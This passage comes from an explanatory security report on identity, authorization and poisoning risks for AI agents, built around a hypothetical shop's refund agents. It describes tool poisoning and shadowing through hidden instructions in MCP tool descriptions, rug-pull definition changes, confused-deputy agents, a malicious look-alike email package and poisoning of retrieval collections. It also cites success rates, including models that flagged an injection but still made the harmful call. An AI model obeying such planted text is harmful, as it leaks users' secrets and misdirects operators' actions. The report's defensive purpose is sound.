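Kasselman and colleagues want the log entry for each decision to include the agent, the person it acts for, the resource, the action, the outcome, the time and an identifier that links related events. The kettle refund might produce the following entries. The last one shows a mistaken second attempt.

| Time | Customer | Acting agent | Earlier agent | Called | Request | Decision |
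|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | 4821 | Orchestrator | None | Payment agent | Refund £39, order 7316 | Allowed |
| 10:02:12 | 4821 | Payment agent | Orchestrator | Refund tool | Refund £39, order 7316 | Allowed |
| 10:02:40 | 4821 | Payment agent | Orchestrator | Refund tool | Refund £139, order 7316 | Refused: over limit |

All three entries would share a transaction number. The log should also record any risk warning that affected a decision. It should store a token's identifier or hash instead of the token itself, since a thief could copy a working token from the log.

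The retrieval agent is missing from these entries, although its summary helped decide the refund, because a delegation chain records only who passed on permission. The shop therefore has to log the summaries and their sources separately. Under RFC 8693, a server may base its access decision on the customer and the acting agent, but not on earlier agents in the chain, which are listed for information only.

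### Authenticating messages between agents

ASD's ACSC warns that attackers could alter, replay or forge messages between agents. If the payment agent accepted any well-formed instruction on the shop's network, an intruder on that network could order refunds without access to the orchestrator. The guidance recommends mutual TLS for every call an agent makes to another agent or a service. TLS encrypts secure web connections, and normally only the server has to prove its identity, but mutual TLS requires both ends to present certificates.

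This works well when the orchestrator connects directly to the payment agent, but a gateway between them often ends one TLS connection and opens another. The payment agent would then see the gateway's certificate instead of the orchestrator's. Kasselman and colleagues therefore describe ways to sign the message itself. With HTTP Message Signatures, the sender signs selected parts of a web request, such as its destination and a hash of its contents, and the signature passes through the gateway with the request. An intermediary can still alter the parts the sender left unsigned.

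A valid signature also does not prevent replay. An attacker who records a signed order for a £39 refund could send it again, and the signature would still match. A proof token, another method in the draft, contains a unique number and a short expiry time. The payment agent can store recent numbers and reject any token that repeats one.

Mutual TLS does not ensure non-repudiation (that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message), although ASD's ACSC says it does. Once the connection is open, both ends protect the data with keys they share, so a recording cannot prove to an outsider which of them wrote a message. A signed message is better evidence, as long as nobody else had the signing key.

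### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named the confused deputy problem in 1988 after a compiler that had permission to write to the directory containing its owner's billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

The procurement agent in the Five Eyes guidance fails in the same way. The organisation checked its broad permissions only once, at deployment, and other agents came to trust whatever it produced. An attacker who took over a minor tool had no right to approve payments, but sent the agent carefully worded requests that got it to approve payments with its own permission. Authentication would not have helped, because the program approving the payments was the procurement agent.

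In another example from the guidance, an agent installs software updates and can write to any file on the company's computers. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it.

The system holding the logs checked only whether the agent was allowed to delete them. If the agent had presented a delegated token naming the insider, the system could also have checked whether the insider was allowed to delete them, and refused the deletion. It needs to check this at every call, because a request can begin with applying a patch and end with deleting logs, and staff may withdraw a permission halfway through a task.

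Kasselman and colleagues similarly hold that a person's click of approval in a chat window does not count as authorization until the authorization server has issued a matching grant. When a staff member approves a £200 refund, the shop should issue a token for £200 on that order. If the approval reached the orchestrator as a line of text, a customer could type the same line. NIST cautions that people who get constant requests start clicking "allow" by reflex, which is a good reason to reserve staff approval for large refunds.

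These checks are weaker when an agent works by itself, as the procurement agent does, because there may be no person whose rights the system can check. The operator then has to write the limits into the task, for instance by naming the contract and the largest payment allowed.

### What a valid identity cannot show

Suppose hidden text in a supplier's notice leads the retrieval agent to report that every kettle buyer is due a refund. The orchestrator passes this on to the payment agent, which has a valid certificate and a token that specifies a real customer, a real order and the right amount. Every check succeeds, so the shop pays a refund it does not owe.

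The certificate shows that the expected program was running on the expected machine when SPIRE last checked, and the token shows that the authorization server approved this kind of action for this customer. Neither can show that the agent's current action is legitimate, because that depends on the text in the model's context. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. A signed statement of purpose would help investigators, but the same model would have to write it, so any text that misled the model could also shape the statement.

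### How credentials fail in practice

In the incidents that companies have reported, intruders mostly found credentials that people had left exposed or that a supplier was storing. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers using ARTEX, an open-source framework for AI-driven security testing, to search the code-sharing site GitHub for OAuth application secrets. Programs use these long-lived passwords to obtain tokens. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that, from 28 October, attackers used secrets that were still valid to sign in to other organisations' systems from a single internet address. In one case they took data from storage accounts and Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing keys and passwords.

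Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) reports that the attackers' agent was taking data from a vault five minutes after starting its search. When some of its requests failed because of a technical error, it corrected them in about 28 seconds without human help. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, sponsored the article, but these details come from Microsoft's investigation.

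In October, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) described a related campaign in which a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used ARTEX to speed up a supply-chain attack involving ConnectWise, a maker of IT management software. The group then abused application credentials across Microsoft 365 customers. Because the agents in these cases belonged to the attackers, the incidents show how quickly someone can exploit an exposed credential, but not how often companies expose the credentials they give their own agents.

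A theft in 2025 was closer to the shop's situation. Drift, an AI chat product from the sales-software company Salesloft, runs on customers' websites and held OAuth tokens for their other systems. Attackers obtained those tokens and, between 8 and 18 August, copied data from many customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and support records. Google's threat-intelligence staff reported that the attackers searched the data for more credentials and that the theft potentially affected more than 700 organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. The customers had used OAuth, as the standards recommend, but a supplier held the tokens, and the thieves could use them without breaking into Salesforce.

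Many agent tools do not use OAuth. IAMDevBox, a blog on identity management, cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static API keys and 8.5% used OAuth. The analysis gives every published server equal weight, regardless of how widely it is used, and does not measure how many keys have leaked. Static keys are probably common because, as NIST notes, a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a prototype working.

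### A 90-day key and a 10-minute token

A thief can use a stolen credential until it expires or staff revoke it. Suppose the payment company limits the shop to £2,000 of refunds in any 24 hours. A key that lasts 90 days and a token that lasts ten minutes would both allow any refund within that limit, unlike the £39 token.

| | 90-day key | 10-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| Longest possible use | 129,600 minutes | 10 minutes |
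| Average time left, if theft is equally likely at any moment | 45 days | 5 minutes |
| Largest loss if nobody notices | £180,000 | £2,000 |
| Largest loss if staff revoke after three days | £6,000 | £2,000 |

The key lasts 12,960 times as long as the token, but the daily limit on refunds keeps the largest loss from it to 90 times the token's, or three times if staff act within three days. Neither that limit nor a short lifetime does much to protect customer records, because a thief may be able to copy a database in less than ten minutes.

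How a credential leaks also matters. A ten-minute token that a developer accidentally published on GitHub would probably have expired before anyone found it. The Microsoft case was worse because the attackers found a permanent secret and could use it to obtain new tokens. Kasselman and colleagues therefore recommend that agents authenticate to the authorization server with short-lived credentials rather than permanent secrets.

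Operators can also tie a token to a private key. Under a standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, the agent signs each request with that key, so a thief who copies only the token from a log cannot use it. This gives little protection against an intruder who controls the payment agent's machine and can use the key there. Short credential lifetimes do not help either while the intruder has access, because the software will keep renewing the credentials.

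### The state of the standards

The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and draft-ietf-wimse-aims has replaced it. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has approved it. Several specifications that the July version relied on, including those for transaction tokens and WIMSE credentials, were also still drafts.

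Sheffer supported the work but thought it fitted some organisations better than others. A company that builds and runs its own agents can attest them, but one that rents agents from several vendors may be unable to inspect them or give them identities. Sheffer also asked when an agent needs OAuth in addition to a workload identity, and suggested that identity alone could be enough for calls that stay within one organisation and involve no delegation. At the shop, that would cover the retrieval agent reading the returns policy, which needs no customer's permission.

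The July version also excludes the step most particular to agents, in which a person or system turns a request such as "sort out this refund" into a list of permissions. The draft assumes that this has happened before the agent asks for a token. Booth and colleagues similarly ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions cannot be fully predicted at deployment.

MCP mainly uses OAuth for authorization and follows the OAuth 2.1 draft, according to Booth and colleagues. The protocol's June 2025 version required clients to name the server they wanted a token for, and servers to reject tokens meant for anyone else. It also prohibited servers from forwarding a client's token to another service. These rules prevent a careless or malicious server from reusing the shop's token elsewhere. However, authorization was optional in that version, and the rules covered only connections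 over the web. A server on the user's own computer was supposed to read its credentials from local settings instead, which may be another reason static keys are so common.

NIST's project is at an earlier stage. Its February 2026 concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*), and the agency plans to build a demonstration with commercial products. It has published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* from the NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre ("SI" stands for super intelligence). The comments also informed the *Back to the Future* post, which covers shared credentials, static keys, broad access, agents running under employees' accounts and too much reliance on human approval. NIST regards these mostly as old problems that agents make worse.

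The concept paper limits the project to agents inside organisations, where the operator has more control. It excludes retrieval-augmented generation, so the shop would need to find advice on document permissions elsewhere. It also excludes external agents from untrusted sources, such as a shopping assistant that a customer sends to ask for a refund.

### Workload standards or decentralised identifiers

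External agents are the main reason to consider decentralised identifiers. The holder controls the identifier's keys, and others can look up the public key without relying on one central provider. These identifiers are usually paired with verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the holder. For example, a bank might sign a credential stating that a shopping assistant acts for a particular customer and may spend up to £100.

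SpruceID, an identity company, wants agents to carry their permissions as verifiable credentials in a digital wallet, so that any organisation can inspect them. In *Re*, a comment on NIST's concept paper, astral100 (2026) asks NIST to add decentralised identifiers to its project but accepts OAuth and SPIFFE for use inside companies. Beaudet and Rufrano also favour extending established standards over replacing them. Their view carries some weight because it comes from a blockchain trade group, which might have been expected to want something new. ASD's ACSC lists decentralised identifiers alongside managed identity services and conventional certificates without choosing between them.

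The shop has little reason to use them for its own four agents. It already controls the machines, knows which programs should run on them and can remove an agent in one place. If permissions were kept in wallets, every recipient would also have to check whether the shop had withdrawn them, or risk acting on outdated permissions.

A shop cannot attest a customer's shopping assistant, because it runs on somebody else's computer. A decentralised identifier would let the shop recognise the same assistant on a later visit. It would not show who runs the assistant, and a fraudster can create thousands of identifiers, so the shop would still need a credential from a bank or another issuer it trusts. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops passwordless sign-in, is also looking at credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST describes that work as in its early phases. Until such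 credentials are common, the shop can ask customers to sign in themselves and give their assistants limited permission through OAuth.

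## Tool names, descriptions and schemas

A token limits what the payment agent can do with the payment company's tools. Before the agent can use these tools, its model needs text from the payment company that describes them. This text, called tool metadata, consists of each tool's name, description, input format and annotations, and the model uses it to select when and how to use the tool. Whoever writes the metadata can influence the agent, even if the agent never calls the tool.

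### How an agent learns of a tool

During the shop's trial, the payment agent can only check on refunds, so suppose the payment company's server offers it a single lookup tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's July specification, sets out the exchange. The shop's client sends a request called `tools/list`, and the server returns a definition like this one:

```json
{
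  "name": "refund_lookup",
  "title": "Refund status",
  "description": "Return the status and amount of the refund for one order.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order": {
        "type": "string",
        "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}$",
        "description": "Four-digit order number"
      }
    },
    "required": ["order"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
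  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

The client places the tool's name, description and input schema in the model's context. The schema defines which arguments the tool accepts, in this case a single four-digit order number. When the kettle customer asks where the money is, the model picks `refund_lookup` and outputs that name with the argument "7316". The client sends both to the server in a `tools/call` request and adds the server's response to the context.

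| Field | Do people see it? | Does the model see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Often | Yes |
| Title | Yes, it exists for display | Depends on the client |
| Description | Often shortened or hidden | Yes, in full |
| Input schema | Rarely | Yes, including the description of each argument |
| Annotations | Indirectly, through confirmation prompts | Depends on the client |

The specification calls the description "human-readable", yet the person who approves a tool may see only its title.

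Annotations are claims about how a tool behaves. A client might skip the confirmation prompt for `refund_lookup` because the server marks it as read-only. But a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway, as the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledged in a March post. The specification therefore requires clients to distrust annotations unless they trust the server, and the post advises operators to rely on network controls or sandboxing for anything they need to guarantee.

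### Instructions hidden in descriptions

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this failure tool poisoning. The company, which developed security software for agents, connected the coding assistant Cursor to a server with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Hidden instructions in the tool's description got Cursor to read private files, including login keys, and send their contents to the server as an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window did not show the full argument.

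In a second demonstration, the researchers also connected a trusted server that had a tool for sending email. The adding tool's description contained false rules about the email tool, and the assistant then sent every message to the wrong address. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The conversation log would show only calls to the trusted tool, so someone investigating the misdirected emails might never look at the adding tool.

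In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often such attacks work, using 1,348 test cases built on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. In each case, they added a poisoned tool to a server's real ones, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded its tool call. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a legitimate tool to carry out the hidden instructions.

Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The models included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several from DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 72.8%. More capable models were often more vulnerable than weaker ones, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their being better at following instructions. Switching on step-by-step reasoning in one small Qwen model raised the attack success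 rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused outright most often, but in less than 3% of cases.

Those models are now old. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models on 45 attack scenarios in July 2026. They ran each model through 11 frameworks (libraries for building agents) and directly through OpenAI's API. They also ran the tools, planted a secret in the agent's files and set up a server to record anything sent to it. Overall, the attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time.

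| Developer | Attack success rate by model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 0.4%; Opus 4.8, 1.5%; Sonnet 5, 1.9%; Haiku 4.5, 12.5%; Sonnet 4.5, 14.5% |
| DeepSeek | R1, 3.6%; V3.2, 44.0% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B, 4.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, 12.4%; GPT-OSS-120B, 38.1% |
| Mistral | Large 2, 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B, 34.3%; Large 3, 43.7% |
| Zhipu | GLM-5, 24.3% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout, 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick, 44.1% |
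| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B, 29.8% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro, 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones, but Mistral's did worse, so a newer model is not necessarily more resistant. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of its 530 runs, a much higher rate than those in MCPTox. Recognising an attack did not always prevent it. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

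In these percentages, "success" usually means that the agent issued a call aimed at the attacker. The secret reached the recording server in only 12.1% of the successes. Many of the other calls went to dummy tools that sent nothing. The figure for Claude Fable 5 excludes runs that ended in errors, mostly because the provider's content filter stopped them. Counting all of those runs as successful attacks would raise the figure to 13.5%, although the attack also ends when the filter stops a run.

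Comparing rates across studies is also risky. DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's study. The model may have been more resistant to the newer scenarios, or it may have made fewer working tool calls. The study did not measure how well the models did their tasks without poisoning, so its results cannot show which. Its scenarios also came from published techniques, which may have been in some models' training data. An attacker who tailored the text to one model might do better.

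Tool poisoning seems to be much rarer on public servers than in laboratories. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and scanned the source code of 14,353. The scanner found no overt tool poisoning, but it extracted tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories and could not recognise disguised instructions. The published code it scanned may also differ from what a running server returns.

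### Descriptions written to win selection

ASD's ACSC warns that a persuasive description can lead a model to call a tool disproportionately often, even if the description contains no hidden instruction. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that some edits to descriptions increased a tool's use by GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B up to tenfold. In *ToolTweak* (2025), repeatedly rewording names and descriptions raised a tool's share of selections from about 20% to as much as 81%. The same wording often worked on other models too.

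Models choose some tools more often than equivalent ones even when nobody is trying to exploit this bias. *BiasBusters* (2025) documents the pattern, although its tests used artificial requests, all in English. Customers may get a higher price or slower service as a result. The bias becomes a security problem when the favoured tool belongs to someone who wants the customer's data.

Newer models are only sometimes harder to manipulate. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) covers tools that web pages offer to agents, and compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one attack based on wording, the success rate fell from 75% on the older Claude model to 38% on the newer one, but rose from 72% to 78% between the GPT models. Another attack had the opposite pattern, succeeding more often on the newer Claude model and less often on the newer GPT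 model. When the malicious tool only had to be present, nearly every attempt succeeded on both old and new models. A model can hardly reject a tool based on its description if nothing in the description is wrong.

*ToolTweak* reports that paraphrasing descriptions and filtering out unnatural wording each made tool selection more even. A simpler option for the shop is to connect only the one refund tool it needs, so that the model never has to choose between rival tools.

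### Definitions that change after approval

A server returns its tool list each time a client requests it, and the specification allows the list to change. Staff might therefore approve a harmless description in March, and the model might receive a different one in April. Security researchers call a malicious change of this kind a rug pull. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes a demonstration involving WhatsApp in which a server showed a benign description at installation and replaced it after its second use.

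According to *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), two weaknesses in clients make this possible. Once a user has approved a tool, clients typically do not fetch and check its full definition again before each use. If the tool's name and version stay the same, nothing triggers a new request for approval. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, also lists the lack of an alert when a definition changes.

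Kraishan measured how often public servers change. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, something changed while every identifier stayed the same, and 370 servers (4.2%) moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can tell a routine move from a takeover.

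Many of the silent changes were probably rewritten summaries. The registry stores a description of each server but not the definitions of its tools, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the text that models read has changed. The missing definitions also make the public registry less useful for detecting rug pulls.

### Look-alike tools and servers

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only by an added term such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of the groups, different developers maintained the packages. Most of these developers may well be honest, but a user who only partly remembers a name has little information for choosing the right package.

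One such package, an MCP server called `postmark-mcp`, stole email. Somebody uploaded it to npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, where the email-delivery company Postmark had not published an MCP server of its own. According to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*, the uploader had copied a legitimate project of the same name from GitHub. The first 15 versions appeared harmless, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the uploader a hidden copy of every email.

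ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to 17 September. If these dates are right, the uploader spent two days building trust. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, appeared on 26 September. Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, reported about 1,500 downloads a week, which is not a count of victims. An assistant using the package would have had no sign of the theft, because the emails it asked the tool to send still arrived.

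A client may also connect to two servers that both offer a tool called `search`, since the specification does not require tool names to be unique across servers. The NSA warns that the client may then run the wrong tool.

### Who checks the definitions

Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of the 11 frameworks and found that all of them passed tool descriptions to the model without checking the content. They sent five reports of such problems to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library should pass on exactly what the server provides. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted, and deepset, which makes Haystack, expects users to vet servers as they would any other outside service.

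The vendors' argument is reasonable, since a library's developers can't know which companies its users trust. But vetting a server once doesn't cover later changes, and because of shadowing, trusting a minor tool means trusting it with all the tools beside it. Whoever is right, the shop can't assume that its framework does the checking.

The evidence on protections is also thinner than the evidence on attacks. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on agent security and collected 660 pairs of an attack and a safeguard. Researchers had directly tested the safeguard against the attack for only 278 of these pairs.

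### An approved registry and a full review

The shop's first protection is a short list of servers its agents may connect to. The NSA recommends choosing projects that are still maintained, putting their code through the organisation's strictest review, and listing approved servers in an internal registry. Where possible, the organisation should run the servers itself. For `postmark-mcp`, looking for the package in Postmark's own documentation would have been a useful check.

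Popularity is a poor substitute for this work. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of problems in its code.

Reviewers need to read the raw tool definition, including every argument's description, with invisible characters made visible. They should fetch it with the payment agent's own credentials, because the specification lets a server offer different tools to callers with different permissions.

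Software can help people review tool descriptions but cannot replace that review. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length. It flagged 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Several of the attacks it missed were in another language or worded like a company policy, and some had their instructions outside the description. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that included reasonable instructions to use a related tool instead.

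### Pinning a definition

Pinning means storing a tool's approved definition, or its hash, and rejecting anything that differs. Before computing the hash, the client puts the definition into a standard form with the fields in a fixed order, so that a harmless change of layout does not cause a rejection. The hash should cover the whole definition, because a hash of the description alone would not change if somebody added an argument.

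Suppose the shop's payments manager approves `refund_lookup` on 1 December. Three days later, the client fetches the list again and computes a different hash. (The hashes below are invented and shortened.)

| | Approved on 1 December | Received on 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | 5e1c… | b90a… |
| Description | Return the status and amount of the refund for one order. | Unchanged |
| Arguments | Order number, four digits | Order number, four digits; optional customer note, any text |
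| Annotation | Read-only | Read-only |

The client blocks calls to the tool. It also keeps the new definition out of the model's context, because a poisoned description can affect how the model uses other tools even if the poisoned tool is never called. It then sends the payments manager both versions with the difference marked, since the hash shows only that something has changed. Meanwhile, the orchestrator tells customers that it cannot check refunds at the moment.

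The payments manager contacts the payment company through its usual support line. The company says the note helps its staff answer questions. That is a reasonable purpose, but the model could fill the note with a customer's address or complaint, which the shop has no need to send. Because the note is an optional argument, the manager keeps the approved definition, and the client keeps giving that copy to the model. If the company had made the note required, the manager would have had to approve a new version or stop using the tool.

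The client must make this comparison every time it fetches the list. MCP servers can send a message announcing changes, but a malicious server would not send it. Shaikh and Montaruli reported rug pulls to the maintainers of MCP's development kit, who replied that protection depends on the client's side reviewing tool calls, "not a notification the attacker controls". The client should also block any tool that is not on the approved list, because the hash of `refund_lookup` would still match if the payment company added a second tool.

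Among the servers that changed in Kraishan's data, the median gap between changed versions was one day. If changes require renewed approval, an organization with 50 servers could get so many requests that staff approve them by reflex, which is another reason to connect only a few servers. Kraishan suggests always asking for new consent when a server moves to another host, and showing users exactly what differs between versions.

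### Separate namespaces and typed arguments

A namespace is a prefix that distinguishes names from different sources. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients add one to each tool name. It warns against using a server's self-reported name as the prefix, because two servers may report the same name. The shop could choose the prefix `payments`, so that the client presents the tool to the model as `payments.refund_lookup` and can send each call to the right server.

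Rejecting duplicate names helped in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks, refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios that reused a legitimate tool's name. Attacks on it succeeded 16.6% of the time overall, compared with 23% to 26% for nine of the other set-ups. Prefixes do not prevent shadowing, because a description can still refer to another tool by its full name. To prevent shadowing, the shop can avoid connecting unrelated servers to the same agent. If the payment agent connects only to the payment company, no supplier's tool description reaches its context directly.

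Typed arguments limit what a misled model can send. The approved schema for `refund_lookup` allows only four digits, so a call containing a customer's address fails the check. Invariant Labs' first demonstration relied on an extra text argument with no limit on its contents. The specification requires servers to validate their inputs, but a malicious server would accept input that the schema disallows, so the shop's client has to check each call against the approved schema before sending it.

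This kind of check is especially useful because attacks on arguments often succeeded in both large studies. In MCPTox, tampering with the arguments of a legitimate call succeeded 46.7% of the time on average, more than the other methods. Shaikh and Montaruli recorded their highest rate, 51.9%, for attacks they call parameter binding.

A schema checks the form of an argument but not whether it is correct. Order number 7317 also has four digits but may belong to another customer. The shop's code should therefore check that the order belongs to the signed-in customer, using records that the model cannot change.

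### What a signature leaves open

A hash cannot show who wrote a definition. The shop could detect an impostor if the payment company signed its definitions and the shop got the public key from the real company. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler propose using OAuth to tie tool definitions to their publishers in a similar way.

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a signature proves who published a file but not what it does when it runs. The paper cites the backdoor in XZ, a widely used compression program, which reached users in releases that a maintainer had signed. A dishonest insider at the payment company could sign a harmful tool, or an honest employee could sign one without noticing a compromised component.

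Carelessness is probably the more common problem. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes an automated analysis of 10,121 MCP servers that produced 27,123 findings. The researchers checked 150 of these by hand and confirmed 124 in a sandbox. Some flaws appeared only when an agent used several tools in sequence, so a reviewer who approved each tool separately could miss them. Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of the scanned servers had a serious weakness, most often because they accepted network connections without adequate access controls.

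A tool's code can change while its definition stays the same. The theft in `postmark-mcp` took one line of code inside the server, and the email tool's description could have stayed unchanged. A client that had pinned only the definition would then have found a matching hash and kept sending email. Pinning the package at version 1.0.15 would have kept the malicious line out, but it would also have delayed any genuine security fixes.

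The shop cannot pin code that runs on the payment company's computers. The company could rewrite its refund program without changing the name, description, schema or signature of `refund_lookup`. The shop can still control what it sends to the company, which for this tool is a four-digit order number.

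## Retrieval collections and agent memory

A refund decision also depends on text outside the tool definitions, including the documents the retrieval agent searches and the notes the orchestrator keeps. Someone who gets a false statement into either store can change what the shop pays without stealing a credential or altering a tool. Security researchers call this poisoning, a term they also use for tampering with a model's training data. However, poisoning a retrieval collection doesn't change the model's weights.

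### From a document to the model's context

Several steps separate a document from the model that reads it, and different people can influence each one.

| Step | What happens | Who can influence it | Who can read the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Software copies documents and extracts their text | Support staff; suppliers, through notices | Support staff; import software |
| Splitting | Software cuts each document into passages | Developers, who set the length; authors, through layout | Import software |
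| Embedding | A model turns each passage into a list of numbers | Data team, which chooses the model | The model's provider, if another company runs it |
| Indexing | Software stores the numbers with the passages | Index administrators | Administrators; anyone with a backup |
| Similarity search | Software finds the passages closest to the question | Customers, who word the question; authors | Retrieval agent |
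| Ranking | A second model re-scores the best matches | Data team; authors | Ranking software, and its provider if there is one |
| Insertion | Software adds the top passages to the context | Developers, who set the number | Retrieval agent; through its summary, the orchestrator and the customer |

Suppliers have access only to the first step, but the wording of their notices also affects the search and the ranking. Splitting text into passages can cause errors even without an attacker. If the rule on returns is in one passage and "except sale items" is in the next, the retrieval agent may retrieve only the rule.

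### How the search picks a passage

Engineers call each list of numbers a vector. Many systems compare the question's vector with each passage's by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

The dot product, q · p, multiplies the matching numbers in q and p and adds the results. The length of a vector, |q|, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the example vectors below have three numbers each, and each vector has length 3.

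| Text | Vector | Dot product with the question | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a cracked kettle | (1, 2, 2) | | |
| Rule on damaged goods | (2, 1, 2) | 8 | 8 ÷ 9 = 0.89 |
| Notice on delivery charges | (2, 2, −1) | 4 | 4 ÷ 9 = 0.44 |

The search returns the rule on damaged goods first. Some systems rank by dot product alone, which favours long vectors. If the delivery notice had the vector (6, 6, −3), its cosine similarity would still be 0.44, but its dot product would rise to 12 and it would rank above the rule. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that dot-product search is particularly vulnerable because it gives attackers more room to raise a passage's score.

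Neither measure checks whether the text is true. Changing "30 days" to "300 days" in the returns policy would probably move its vector very little, so the search would still find it.

### What a poisoned passage has to do

To change an answer, a poisoned passage must reach the model's context, and the model must then adopt what it says. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, treat these as separate conditions, and a passage can easily meet only one of them. A false notice about kettle refunds might rank highly and still fail, because the retrieval agent also reads the genuine rule and prefers it. A very convincing false rule does nothing if the search never finds it. (A passage can also sway the model by giving it orders, which is prompt injection, but a plain false statement may be enough.)

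*PoisonedRAG* (2024) presented the first attack of this kind. The attack succeeded 90% of the time when an attacker inserted five false texts per target question into a collection of millions. The size of the collection gave little protection because the model reads only the few passages that best match the question, and five well-matched texts can crowd out the rest.

### Tests in more realistic systems

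The early tests mostly used whole documents and a single search. According to *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026), production systems typically split documents and then use a reranker, a model that reads the question and a passage together and scores how well they fit. Three groups measured how PoisonedRAG's success changed under conditions closer to these. The figures below are all for Natural Questions, a public set of questions people typed into a search engine.

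| Study | Change to the system | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | More passages with the correct answer | 62% | 11% |
| Yang and colleagues | A reranker trained only on clean text | 73% | 32% or 35%, depending on the reranker |
| Nie and colleagues | Splitting and a reranker | 88% | 13% |

Splitting weakened the attack because it often separated the words that matched the question from the rest of the false text. The rerankers ranked incoherent passages lower. Yang and colleagues also added the question to every candidate passage before ranking, which removed the advantage of poisoned texts that already contained it.

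These gains shrink when the attacker knows about them. Nie and colleagues adapted their own attack to splitting and reranking, and it succeeded 92% of the time with GPT-4o. Four published defences reduced that only to between 69% and 84%. One newer attack still succeeded half the time in Zhang and colleagues' enlarged collection, down from 88%.

Adding correct passages seems the most dependable of the three changes, since it gives the model evidence against the false claim. It suits a collection drawn from many independent sources. But the shop has only one returns policy, and copying it into ten help pages would create ten places where an old version could remain.

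The models in these tests are also old. The newest that Nie and colleagues used, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max, came out in 2025. Later models may be better or worse at noticing that two passages conflict.

### Detectors and the tests behind them

Many published defences try to detect poisoned passages after the search and remove them before they reach the model. Their reported results are often close to perfect. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined 21 published evaluations and found that many used poisoned texts that were easy to detect. In eight, the poisoned texts contained the target question word for word. In another five, they stood out by their length or repetition. For one test set, counting words was enough to separate poisoned from clean text almost perfectly.

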